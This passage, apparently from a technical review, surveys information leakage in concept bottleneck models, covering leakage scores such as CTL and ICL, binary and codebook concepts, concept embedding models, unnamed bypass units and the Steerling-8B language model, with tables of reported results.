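Parisini and colleagues' own scores compare the mutual information in the predicted concepts with the mutual information in the true ones. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ;y)/H(y)).

It is the extra share of the answer's entropy that the predicted concept supplies. The interconcept leakage (ICL) of concepts i and j is

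ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

ICL is the extra information that two predicted concepts hold about each other. Like CTL, it is expressed as a share. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

In the OR example, the answer is "yes" three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If c₁ is true, the answer is always "yes", and if c₁ is false, the answer is a coin flip, which leaves 0.5 bits of entropy on average. The true concept therefore supplies 0.31 bits, or 38% of the answer's entropy. The leaking score supplies 100%, so its CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

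For the ICL, each leaking score takes three values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The two scores together identify one of four equally likely combinations, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. Their mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.67. The true concepts are independent, so their mutual information is zero and the ICL is 0.67.

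The table applies every test to the example, assuming exact measurement.

| Test | Faithful encoder | Leaking encoder, head uses one score | Leaking encoder, head adds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Surplus accuracy, Λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I(y;ĉ\|c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention loss, S_int | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| OIS | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| CTL | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ICL | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

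Scores for trained models have to be estimated, and Parisini and colleagues use a method based on distances between neighbouring data points. CTL and ICL stayed close to 0 for hard models. To check the scores on leaking models, the team trained soft and logit models with a range of λ values and correlated each score with S_int. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in step with the accuracy lost under intervention.

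| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number task, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-number task, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (simple 2D shapes), uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
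| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlates with S_int more strongly than the OIS does on all eight datasets, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 against −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS. ICL does slightly worse than the OIS on three of the eight, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform it. S_int is also an imperfect reference, since by their own account it misses some leakage. CTL's correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions could therefore reflect a fault in CTL, in S_int or in both.

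The scores helped identify causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage, but not to 0, and the minimum was higher for logits than for probabilities. Raising λ further could make training fail or increase leakage again. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A head too simple for the task had a similar effect in 7 of 9 comparisons. One comparison used a version of the three-number task on which a linear head could reach only 68.7% accuracy when given the true concepts. When such a head trains together with the encoder, the encoder can lower the loss by building the missing part of the calculation into the concept scores. Linear heads are popular because people can read their weights, so a choice made for interpretability can cause leakage.

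### Low scores from a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model on the robot images. In this test, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
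| Energy-based concept model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model predicts the robot's type from an encoding of the image and switches to its concepts only when someone intervenes. It looks almost free of leakage because its initial prediction bypasses the concept scores, which therefore hold little extra information. On the CLIP-labelled set, allowing one concept correction per robot cut the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

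The standard model's CTL of 0.052 may mislead in the opposite direction. Its head appears to take yes/no values, since replacing its concept scores with its own rounded answers changed nothing. If so, the CTL reflects information in the encoder's probabilities that never reaches the head. Both leakage scores describe the concept values, so interpreting them requires a separate check of which values the head uses. These results come from one training run, so the order of the other models is less certain than the explanation for the energy-based one.

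### Leakage in a multimodal model

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied the scores to a model that predicts a news article's category from its abstract and photograph. A language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, proposed the concepts, and the researchers computed each concept's "true" value from its similarity to the text and the image. Their jointly trained model reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck.

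Concepts that the model predicted poorly had significantly higher CTL than those it predicted moderately or very well, and concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. These correlations come from one type of model on one dataset. The baseline is also uncertain, because a similarity score can already contain information about the category that the concept's name does not suggest, and CTL measures only the information the model adds.

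They then added CTL to the training loss. The new term is the squared difference between how much information the predicted concept and the true concept carry about the answer, so it penalises a concept for losing information as well as for gaining it. They also replaced the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept. This head can represent more complex relationships, and a person can still inspect each curve. They report that leakage fell sharply and that their method had the best trade-off between accuracy, concept detection and leakage among those they compared.

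A leakage score is less useful as a test once a model has been trained to reduce it. The training penalty applies to each concept separately, so the loss still rewards any information about the answer that only a combination of concepts reveals. Checking such a model requires a measure that was not used in its training, preferably one that evaluates the concept scores jointly.

### Whether any test can rule out leakage

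A positive result can show that leakage exists. The most direct evidence is accuracy above a reliable ceiling, or a large drop in accuracy after intervention in a model that predicts its concepts well. A CTL, ICL or conditional-information estimate is also evidence if it clearly exceeds the estimator's error.

A result of zero does not establish that a model has no leakage. Suppose that an encoder can compute a random-looking bit r from each image, that the answer y is a fair coin flip, and that neither of the two concepts is related to y. The encoder could hide r in the small digits of the first concept score, and hide a bit in the second that records whether r and y differ. Each concept score alone reveals nothing about y, and the two reveal nothing about each other, so CTL and ICL are both 0. A head that compares the hidden bits still gets every answer right. Training may never find such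 a code, but CTL and ICL could not detect it if it did. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect it here, because the concepts themselves give no information about y, but not in a task where the concepts already determine the answer.

CTL can also miss leakage when a concept's prediction errors offset it. If a predicted concept loses 0.2 bits about the answer through mistakes and gains 0.2 bits from elsewhere in the image, its CTL is 0. Running several tests reduces these gaps, but all of them measure only information about the answer or about other named concepts. A bird's "black wings" score could record where the photographer stood. If that location had nothing to do with the species or its attributes, every test would give 0, even though another module that received the score could still use the location information.

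Ruling out leakage requires an upper limit on how much information the concept scores can carry. That limit has to come from the channel, for example from the number of values each concept can take. Tests on a trained model don't provide one, because each looks for particular information with a particular method.

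## Binary concepts and discrete codes

Rounding concept scores is the simplest way to limit how much information a concept layer can carry. If every concept reaches the head as 0 or 1, n concepts carry at most n bits, however the encoder was trained. Rounding also removes most of the information in a soft score's position between 0 and 1. In the parity experiment without 4s or 5s, both concepts would round to "no" on practically every image, and the head's accuracy would fall to about chance.

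In the bird example, though, the limit is loose. The layer can hold 112 bits, and identifying the species takes only 7.6, so about 104 bits of capacity have no assigned use.

### What the mistakes can carry

The majority vote fixes the correct attribute values for each species, so a hard encoder can use the spare capacity only by getting attributes wrong. If it gets each attribute right 96% of the time, slightly worse than Koh and colleagues' models, and makes its mistakes independently, the error in each attribute has an entropy of H(0.04) = 0.24 bits, and the pattern of mistakes across all 112 has an entropy of about 27 bits. The encoder computes that pattern from the photograph, so all 27 bits are information about the photograph beyond its species.

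This is a calculated upper limit, because independent mistakes have the highest entropy that a 4% error rate allows, and real mistakes seem to cluster. An encoder with independent 4% errors would get all 112 attributes right on only 1% of photographs, whereas a hard model that Havasi and colleagues trained did so on 68.0%. If that model's mistakes were independent, its error rate would be about 0.3% and the pattern of mistakes would hold under 4 bits. If it instead erred only by giving another species' complete attribute list, only 200 lists could appear and the layer would carry at most 7.6 bits, mistakes included.

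To read the pattern, a receiver would also need the correct list, which a module could find by storing all 200 lists and choosing the nearest one. It would then need to infer what each kind of mistake implies about the photograph. A head trained only on true concepts has had no chance to learn this, because its training data contained no mistakes.

An encoder and a receiver that learned together could pass much more information at the same error rate. Suppose the encoder writes an eight-bit number, which can take 256 values, into eight agreed attributes and leaves the other 104 correct. The eight attributes are wrong about half the time, so the average attribute error is 3.6%, close to that of Koh and colleagues' models. If the receiver knows the correct value of every attribute, the encoder can instead send a message by getting one chosen attribute wrong, or none. That gives 113 possible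 messages, or 6.8 bits, with an attribute error below 1%. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a private code, but high concept accuracy would not rule it out.

### What hard concepts cost

Havasi and colleagues asked how much accuracy a model loses when its concept values must be binary. Their hard model uses independent training. At test time, the encoder assigns each concept a probability. The model then samples 200 binary concept vectors from these probabilities and averages the head's predictions.

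The improved version is autoregressive: it predicts the concepts one after another, conditioning each prediction on the values already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", it can make "scales" very unlikely, whereas an ordinary encoder may draw both. The table gives results on the bird data, where "all concepts right" means that all 112 are correct at once.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
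|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

On species prediction, the plain hard model is 3.2 points behind the best soft model, and the autoregressive model is 1.0 behind. On a second task, predicting a hospital early-warning score from 22 concepts, the autoregressive model scored 48.5%, slightly ahead of the best soft model at 48.0%. The bird comparison is slightly confounded, because the hard models had a two-layer head and trained for 150 to 200 passes over the data, while the soft ones had a linear head and trained for 60. The autoregressive model's main drawback is computing time. The paper reports that training it on the bird task took about 4.6 hours, against 0.9 for a soft model.

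An intervention that corrects a late concept in such a chain should also change the probabilities of earlier ones. If a person sets "scales" to "yes", the computer draws lists of concepts with that value fixed and weights each list by the probability that the model would have given to "scales" after the concepts already in it, so lists that contain "fur" get little weight. Both hard models became more accurate as people corrected more concepts, while the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell.

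The 200 draws complicate the capacity count, which applies to a single use. Each list holds at most 112 bits, but a module that kept all 200 lists for one photograph could estimate each underlying probability to within about 0.035. Averaging over draws therefore recovers some of the information lost in rounding, and the final answer depends on the probabilities again. The independently trained head was not trained to use any information hidden in the probabilities, but a different receiver might use it.

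For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed binary units, 100 for the bird data and 20 for the hospital data. With this addition, the hard model matched a soft joint one when only some of the named concepts were available. The side-channel also adds up to 100 unlabeled bits to the layer's capacity, although their total is known in advance.

### Concepts that mean nothing

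A binary concept can match its definition and still give the head information that its name does not suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s from MNIST, with odd or even as the task. They defined concepts by random planes in pixel space and labelled each image by which side of the plane it fell on. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for a head given binary values and a head given an encoder's soft scores.

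| Random concepts | Binary values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy on parity. Accuracy from the binary values levels off at about 78%, which requires them to carry at least a quarter of a bit of information about parity.

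The way the planes were drawn probably explains part of this. Every pixel got a random weight between 0 and 1, so each concept roughly indicated whether the digit contained more than a certain amount of ink. A 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7, so the amount of ink is a fair guide to parity in this set. A hundred such concepts are mostly redundant, which would account for the plateau.

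Binary answers from more varied planes would reveal more. When a plane passes through the origin in a uniformly random direction, the chance that it separates two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The share of random yes/no concepts on which two inputs differ therefore estimates that angle. The estimate improves as concepts are added, so a long enough list of meaningless binary concepts approximately reproduces the geometry of the data, which is what a classifier needs.

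Real-valued concept scores can preserve all the information in the features once there are as many scores as features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, consider a concept layer that computes k weighted sums of the d features from a pretrained image network, with weights drawn at random and never trained. A linear classifier on these sums can match any linear classifier on the features with expected squared error of at most λ_max(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where w holds the original classifier's weights and λ_max is the variance of the features in their most variable direction. The bound falls linearly with k and reaches zero at k = d, where the layer gives d equations in d unknowns and the classifier on the sums can therefore solve for every feature.

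*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) states a related proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, they remain separable with high probability when the number of random concepts is proportional to the embedding's dimension. The concepts are phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list, each scored by its CLIP similarity to the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 64 random phrases gave 89.8% accuracy, although the embedding has 512 dimensions. Using 512 phrases gave 92.6%, and a classifier on the full embedding gave about 94.6%. Ten easy classes evidently need far fewer phrases than the general result suggests.

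The meaning of the phrases added little accuracy on that dataset. Sixty random phrases gave 89.2%, and 60 concepts that a language model proposed and a selection method picked gave 90.9%. Meaning mattered more on the 200 bird species, where 400 random phrases gave 52.2% and 400 selected concepts gave 65.1%.

### Do hard models leak?

The literature seems to disagree about whether hard concept-bottleneck models (CBMs) leak information. Parisini and colleagues write that "by definition no leakage can be present in hard CBMs", and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also describes leakage as occurring with soft labels. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite the random-concept experiment as proof that hard models leak.

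The two sides use different baselines. Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true concept values hold. When a head receives the exact yes/no values of 100 random cuts, the leakage is therefore zero, even though the head predicts parity correctly 78% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues compare the head's accuracy with chance, which is what a reader would expect from meaningless concepts. On the definition used here, random concepts have high nominal content but uninformative labels. A person who reads "concept 57: yes" gets the same information as the head but can't tell why it matters.

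The claim that hard models cannot leak also depends on the independent training that Parisini and colleagues include in their definition. For example, an encoder that learned "is 4" from ordinary digits will sometimes mistake a 9 for a 4 when it runs on a dataset with the 4s removed. A head trained on these rounded predictions can learn that "4" means odd, which is information that the true values, all "no", do not contain. Rounding limits how much information passes, but independent training keeps the head from using the mistakes, because a head trained on the true values has no reason to associate "4" with odd digits.

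### Sparse heads and trees

If more concepts let more unintended information through, one way to limit the leakage is to let each answer depend on only a few. Srivastava and colleagues train a linear head with a penalty on the size of its weights, part of which pushes small weights to exactly zero. They report the number of effective concepts, which is the number of non-zero weights divided by the number of classes. With five effective concepts, a person can check every concept behind an answer. The table compares random, untrained concept layers with their model at that setting.

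| Images and pretrained network | Random layer | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 75.8% |

The limit separates meaningful from random layers in most rows, but not in the last, where a random layer reached 68.9% and an earlier method with language-model concepts reached 53.5%. The random layer had 512 units, and the head could pick the best five for each of the 200 species. That allows up to 1,000 connections, enough to use every unit. The five inputs are also real numbers. The measure thus limits how many scores feed each class but doesn't bound the layer's information in bits. It also doesn't restrict other modules that read the same scores.

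Sparsity makes explanations more faithful. In three earlier models without a sparsity limit, deleting all but the five largest weights per species changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the predictions, so the top five concepts did not account for the decisions. In VLG-CBM, the same deletion changed 0.12% of predictions.

Leakage can also enter before training starts, through the labels. VLG-CBM has a language model list visual features for each class, and an object detector then searches each photograph only for the features listed under that photograph's class. If "red eye" is listed for one species but not for another that also has red eyes, every bird of the second species gets the label "no" for that concept. The label then partly records the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that VLG-CBM still leaks for this reason, even though it adopts a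 generalised form of the same concept count to control leakage. Rounding would not help, since the class information is in the yes/no value itself.

Sun and colleagues label their training images in a similar way. They ask GPT-4 for five visible parts per class and six descriptions of each part, such as a pointed beak, and give each image only labels that belong to its class. Instead of a trained head, the model uses a fixed table of 0s and 1s that records which concepts belong to which class, and a class's score is the sum of its concepts' probabilities. Two classes with identical lists always get the same score, so the model can't use tiny differences between the probabilities of "fur" and "tail" to tell them apart. But the class labels also help train the encoder, so a concept that belongs to a single class can turn into a detector for that class, whatever the concept is called.

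Their evidence is that deleting the most important concepts reduces accuracy faster than in other models. Srivastava and colleagues note that accuracy reaches its minimum once all the contributing concepts are deleted, so the test depends on how sparse the model is. A model that relies on a few leaking concepts would also pass.

Wang and Paschke arrange the concepts in a decision tree. They build the tree by grouping classes with similar average CLIP embeddings, and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. On CIFAR-10, the first branch separates animals from vehicles. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. A flat model's explanation for one cat image included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, those concepts are on the vehicle side, where they have little effect on the choice between cats and dogs.

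According to their proposition, a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random concepts as a flat layer to keep every branch separable. With 64 random phrases and four branching points, the tree's accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 89.8% for the flat layer. With meaningful concepts, the tree lost no accuracy. It reached 91.6% with about 7 effective concepts, while a flat model reached 90.9% with 58.

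The tree's resistance to random concepts seems to come simply from its smaller layers. Four branching points with 16 phrases each did about as well as one flat layer with 16 phrases, which scored 76.9%. Each score is still a real number, so the tree doesn't limit the information in bits either. The explanations can also be wrong when the answer is right. For a photograph of the clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, one of the strongest concepts on the path was "child-sized cleaning tool".

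### Codes from a learned codebook

Vector quantization gives a network a discrete channel without anyone having to name the concepts first. The sending module computes a vector z and replaces it with the nearest vector in a codebook of K vectors of the same length. The receiving module has the same codebook, so only the index of the chosen vector has to be sent, and it carries at most log₂ K bits.

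The lookup makes training difficult because a small change in z usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the sender gets no signal about how to improve. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, uses the chosen entry in the forward pass and sends the gradient back to z as if the lookup weren't there. Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the sender produces (0.9, 0.7), so the receiver gets (1, 1). If the loss would fall when the first number decreased and the second increased, training adjusts the sender to lower its 0.9 and raise its 0.7. Two extra loss terms keep the approximation close by pulling the chosen entry toward z and z toward the entry.

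The same trick works for rounding a concept to 0 or 1, so designers can train hard concepts jointly with the head. Joint training brings back the incentive to encode extra information, up to one bit per concept.

The capacity of a codebook layer depends on how many lookups it makes. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, who introduced the method in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), compressed 128 by 128 pixel colour images to a 32 by 32 grid with 512 possible codes at each position. Each code takes 9 bits, so the grid's 1,024 positions hold 9,216 bits. That is about 43 times less than the raw image, but 82 times what the 112 hard bird concepts can hold, and more than the roughly 3,360 bits of the soft ones. Discreteness alone doesn't make a channel narrow. A single position with the same codebook would hold 9 bits, a little more than is needed to identify a bird's species.

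Trained networks may use less than this. If only 64 of the 512 codes ever occur, the ceiling drops to 6 bits per position, and neighbouring positions in an image tend to be related, which lowers the total further. The ceiling holds only if the receiver gets only the code. Also passing the difference between z and its code, to recover some accuracy, would remove the limit.

Codes have no stated meaning, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman fine-tuned transformer networks, the design behind current language models, so that each layer's values became a sum of a few codes from a large codebook. This reduced performance only modestly. On an artificial task with far more hidden states than neurons, the network assigned states to distinct codes, and activating a state's code made the network behave as if it were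 in that state. In language models of up to 410 million parameters, they found codes for months of the year and for negative emotions, and could steer the topic of the generated text by activating codes.

These results are encouraging for reading individual codes. They show that some codes have a meaning that a person can recognise and use, but not that every code does, or that a code has no second use in combination with others. Choosing 8 codes from a codebook of 10,000 allows about 2⁹¹ sets, so such a layer could carry about 91 bits for each word or word fragment. A person who had checked all 10,000 codes separately would have seen only a tiny part of what they can express together.

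Automatically generated names need the same caution. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes an earlier model, DN-CBM, that builds its concept layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike codebook entries, these directions have real-valued strengths, so there is no comparable limit on how much information they can carry. DN-CBM names each direction after the text whose CLIP embedding is nearest to it. Some text is always nearest, so even a direction that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise gets a name.

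## Concept embeddings, bypasses and the case for tolerating leakage

Hard concepts limit how much information a layer can carry, but they reduce accuracy when the concept list omits something the answer depends on. Many designers therefore let the layer carry more information while keeping the concept names. Some represent each concept as a vector, and others add unnamed units beside the concepts. Both changes recover much of the lost accuracy, but they also let more unlabelled information reach the head, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

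### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the input for each concept, ĉ⁺ for when the concept is present and ĉ⁻ for when it is absent. From this pair it predicts the probability p that the concept is present, then passes the mixture p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻ to the head. If p is 0.9 for "black wings", the head receives 0.9·ĉ⁺ + 0.1·ĉ⁻, while a person reading the explanation sees only 0.9.

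Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments use a vector of 16 numbers for each concept. With 112 bird concepts, the head would receive 1,792 numbers, which can hold about 57,000 bits, compared with about 3,360 bits for one probability per concept.

The concept loss applies only to p, so it doesn't penalise anything else the vectors contain. Interventions don't remove the extra content either. In a soft CBM, a person who replaces every concept score removes everything the photograph contributed. But in a CEM, setting p to 1 passes all of ĉ⁺ to the head, and the encoder computed ĉ⁺ from the photograph. The person only chooses which of two image-derived vectors the head receives for each concept.

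CEMs usually train with random interventions, which set each p to its true value with some probability, often 25%. CEMs trained without them respond only mildly to corrections.

### What the vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues estimated how much information each mixed vector holds about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy. Models with a higher share had higher task accuracy. Concept accuracy did not correlate with this share or with task accuracy, which suggests that CEMs owe much of their task accuracy to information beyond the concepts.

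The vectors also held information about other concepts, and this increased with a heavier concept loss and more frequent interventions. No tested setting both improved concept learning and reduced this interconcept leakage. The CTL and ICL scores of the displayed probabilities, however, fell as supervision increased. Someone who tested only the probabilities would therefore conclude that supervision had reduced leakage, even though interconcept leakage had increased in the vectors that the head uses.

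These estimates are useful for ranking models, but they don't measure how much of the information is excess. Mutual information estimators have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for the true concepts. If two concepts are correlated, a vector that encodes its own concept better will also predict the other one better, which could explain part of the increase.

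They also identified a form of leakage that comes from training with interventions. A vector is aligned if it matches the true value of its concept, as ĉ⁺ does for a bird with black wings. A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector, so training can improve accuracy under intervention by putting more information about the answer in aligned vectors than in unaligned ones. The score for this alignment leakage is the difference in normalised information about the answer between aligned and unaligned vectors, summed over ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻. The score was clearly above zero on the birds and on a version of the three-number task, especially with strong supervision and frequent interventions. Alignment leakage did not appear on the two sets of generated shapes or on the skin lesions.

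Alignment leakage makes it harder to use interventions to test whether a head relies on concepts. When a person corrects "black wings", the species prediction may improve because the newly selected vector adds information about the species beyond the fact that the wings are black. Leakage may also distort what-if questions. Asking what the model would predict if the wings were not black selects the unaligned vector, and the prediction could change simply because that vector is less informative.

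### Unnamed units beside the concepts

A hybrid CBM adds unnamed units to the concept layer and passes all the units to the head. Some residual models instead run a second predictor on the network's internal features and add its output to the prediction from the concepts. The unnamed units and the second predictor are both bypasses.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested several designs on the bird data with only 22 concepts, taken from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. CEMs with random interventions and hybrids with few unnamed units became more accurate as he corrected their concepts. Corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, a jointly trained logit model or a CEM without random interventions. With all 112 concepts, corrections did make these models more accurate, though they helped less than in an independently trained model.

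A bypass causes a problem when it holds information about a concept that someone corrects, because the correction leaves the old information in place. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling concepts and unnamed units together. For each input, the model predicts the mean logit of every unit and the covariances between logits, then samples binary values to pass to the head. With one concept and one unnamed unit, correcting the concept shifts the unit's expected logit by the change in the concept's logit times their covariance divided by the concept's variance, so the unit's expected logit stays the same if the covariance is zero.

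The model also trains with an intervention loss, which is the species error after setting every concept to its true value. The table gives accuracy before any corrections. The animal data has 50 species, and the incomplete version keeps 9 of its 85 concepts.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
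| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 unnamed units, no intervention loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| 20 unnamed units, intervention loss | 71.8% | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Standard network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animals, the models with unnamed units were over 15 points more accurate than the head given the true concepts, so the extra units must carry information that the nine concepts lack. Twenty binary units can form about a million patterns, more than enough to identify the species without any concepts. Yet the model with 20 units responded to corrections even without the intervention loss, so a model that can bypass the concepts completely won't necessarily learn to do so. With 500 units and no intervention loss, correcting the concepts left bird accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the intervention loss made the models respond strongly to corrections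 at both sizes.

Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances for a given input may be small even when a concept and an unnamed unit vary together across inputs. Correcting the concept would then barely change the unnamed unit. They leave what the unnamed units encode to future work.

### When the inputs change

Unnamed information comes from the input, so it may become unreliable when the input differs from the training data. A blurred photograph could produce a misleading vector, and correcting the concepts would not fix it. A model whose head receives only concept values doesn't have this problem once someone has corrected all the values.

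Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken interventions under such shifts, citing his 2025 paper with colleagues, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. That paper also applied dropout to the unnamed part during training, to train the head to predict without it. He borrowed the technique for a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 photographs each, where unnamed units could easily memorise the training images. His 2026 paper accepts the concern about shifts as legitimate but does not address it, so its results on accuracy and corrections apply only to test images that resemble the training images.

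### A language model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words. An annotation system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "gradient descent optimization" and "formal tone". The model also learned about three times as many unnamed concepts without labels.

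An ordinary language model turns a hidden vector h into scores for every possible next word. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

k is the sum of the vectors for the named concepts, each weighted by how active its concept is, and u is the same sum for the unnamed concepts. The residual ε is what remains, h − k − u. The last step is linear, so a word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

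The split does not limit how much information passes through. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to the original vector, and the last step receives as much information as it would in an ordinary model. The residual is as wide as h, roughly 4,000 numbers per token, as implied by the paper's parameter savings. The vectors for the unnamed concepts are combinations of 256 shared directions, so u can carry at most 256 independent numbers per token, fewer than the number of unnamed concepts. Even 256 numbers can hold a lot, since choosing one token from the vocabulary of 100,281 takes at most 16.6 bits.

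Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876, which is the combined size of the named and unnamed concept contributions to a word's score divided by the combined size of those two and the residual. The residual therefore accounts for about 12%. The figure doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones, so the named share could be much lower than 88%.

The measure also adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution would be 8/9, or 89%, even though the net score comes entirely from the residual. In an ablation, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual, which raises the concept contribution to 100% by definition. They kept it in the full model because removing it made the model considerably less capable.

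Several parts of the training discourage leakage. Dropout on ε discourages the model from relying on the residual. Pretraining also replaces k with a version built from the annotated concepts, always at first and at least half the time later, to reduce the language loss's influence on the concept predictions. A loss term penalises linear correlation between k and u but, like concept whitening, does not address other kinds of dependence. This correlation rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which the researchers attribute to heavier masking and less use of the annotated concepts.

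They give an example of what these measures are meant to prevent. A concept named "sports" might also encode information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" to a word would still be exact, but the name would describe only part of what contributed.

### The argument that some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. Because he expects most concept lists to be incomplete, he wants to keep the leakage that makes up for missing concepts. He proposes two conditions for calling it benign. C, X and Y again stand for the true concepts, the input and the answer, and R is the part of the representation that interventions do not change.

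- **Sufficiency**: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Given the concepts, R holds as much information about the answer as the input does.
- **Localization**: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i's representation that an intervention changes, Rᵢ is the rest of it, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The changeable part must tell the head as much about the answer as the true concept would.

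The intervention loss that Marcou and colleagues adopted comes from this argument. When interventions act only on the concept part, the lowest loss a flexible enough head can reach is H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The data fix H(Y|C), so lowering this minimum means increasing I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. Training the encoder on this loss therefore pushes task information into the unnamed part.

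Localization is harder to train for, because the information terms are difficult to estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges anyway, since training favours simple solutions. If the true concept values are already in known positions, using them there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. To test this, he trained a network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values when computing the intervention loss. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This supports the hypothesis, though an ordinary concept encoder reached about 94%.

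His main example is the pair of 22-concept bird models described earlier. One was trained independently, and the other, a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, was trained with the intervention loss.

| Measure | Independent model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top-five weights shared with the independent model | 4.45 (a second run from a different random start) | 4.31 |

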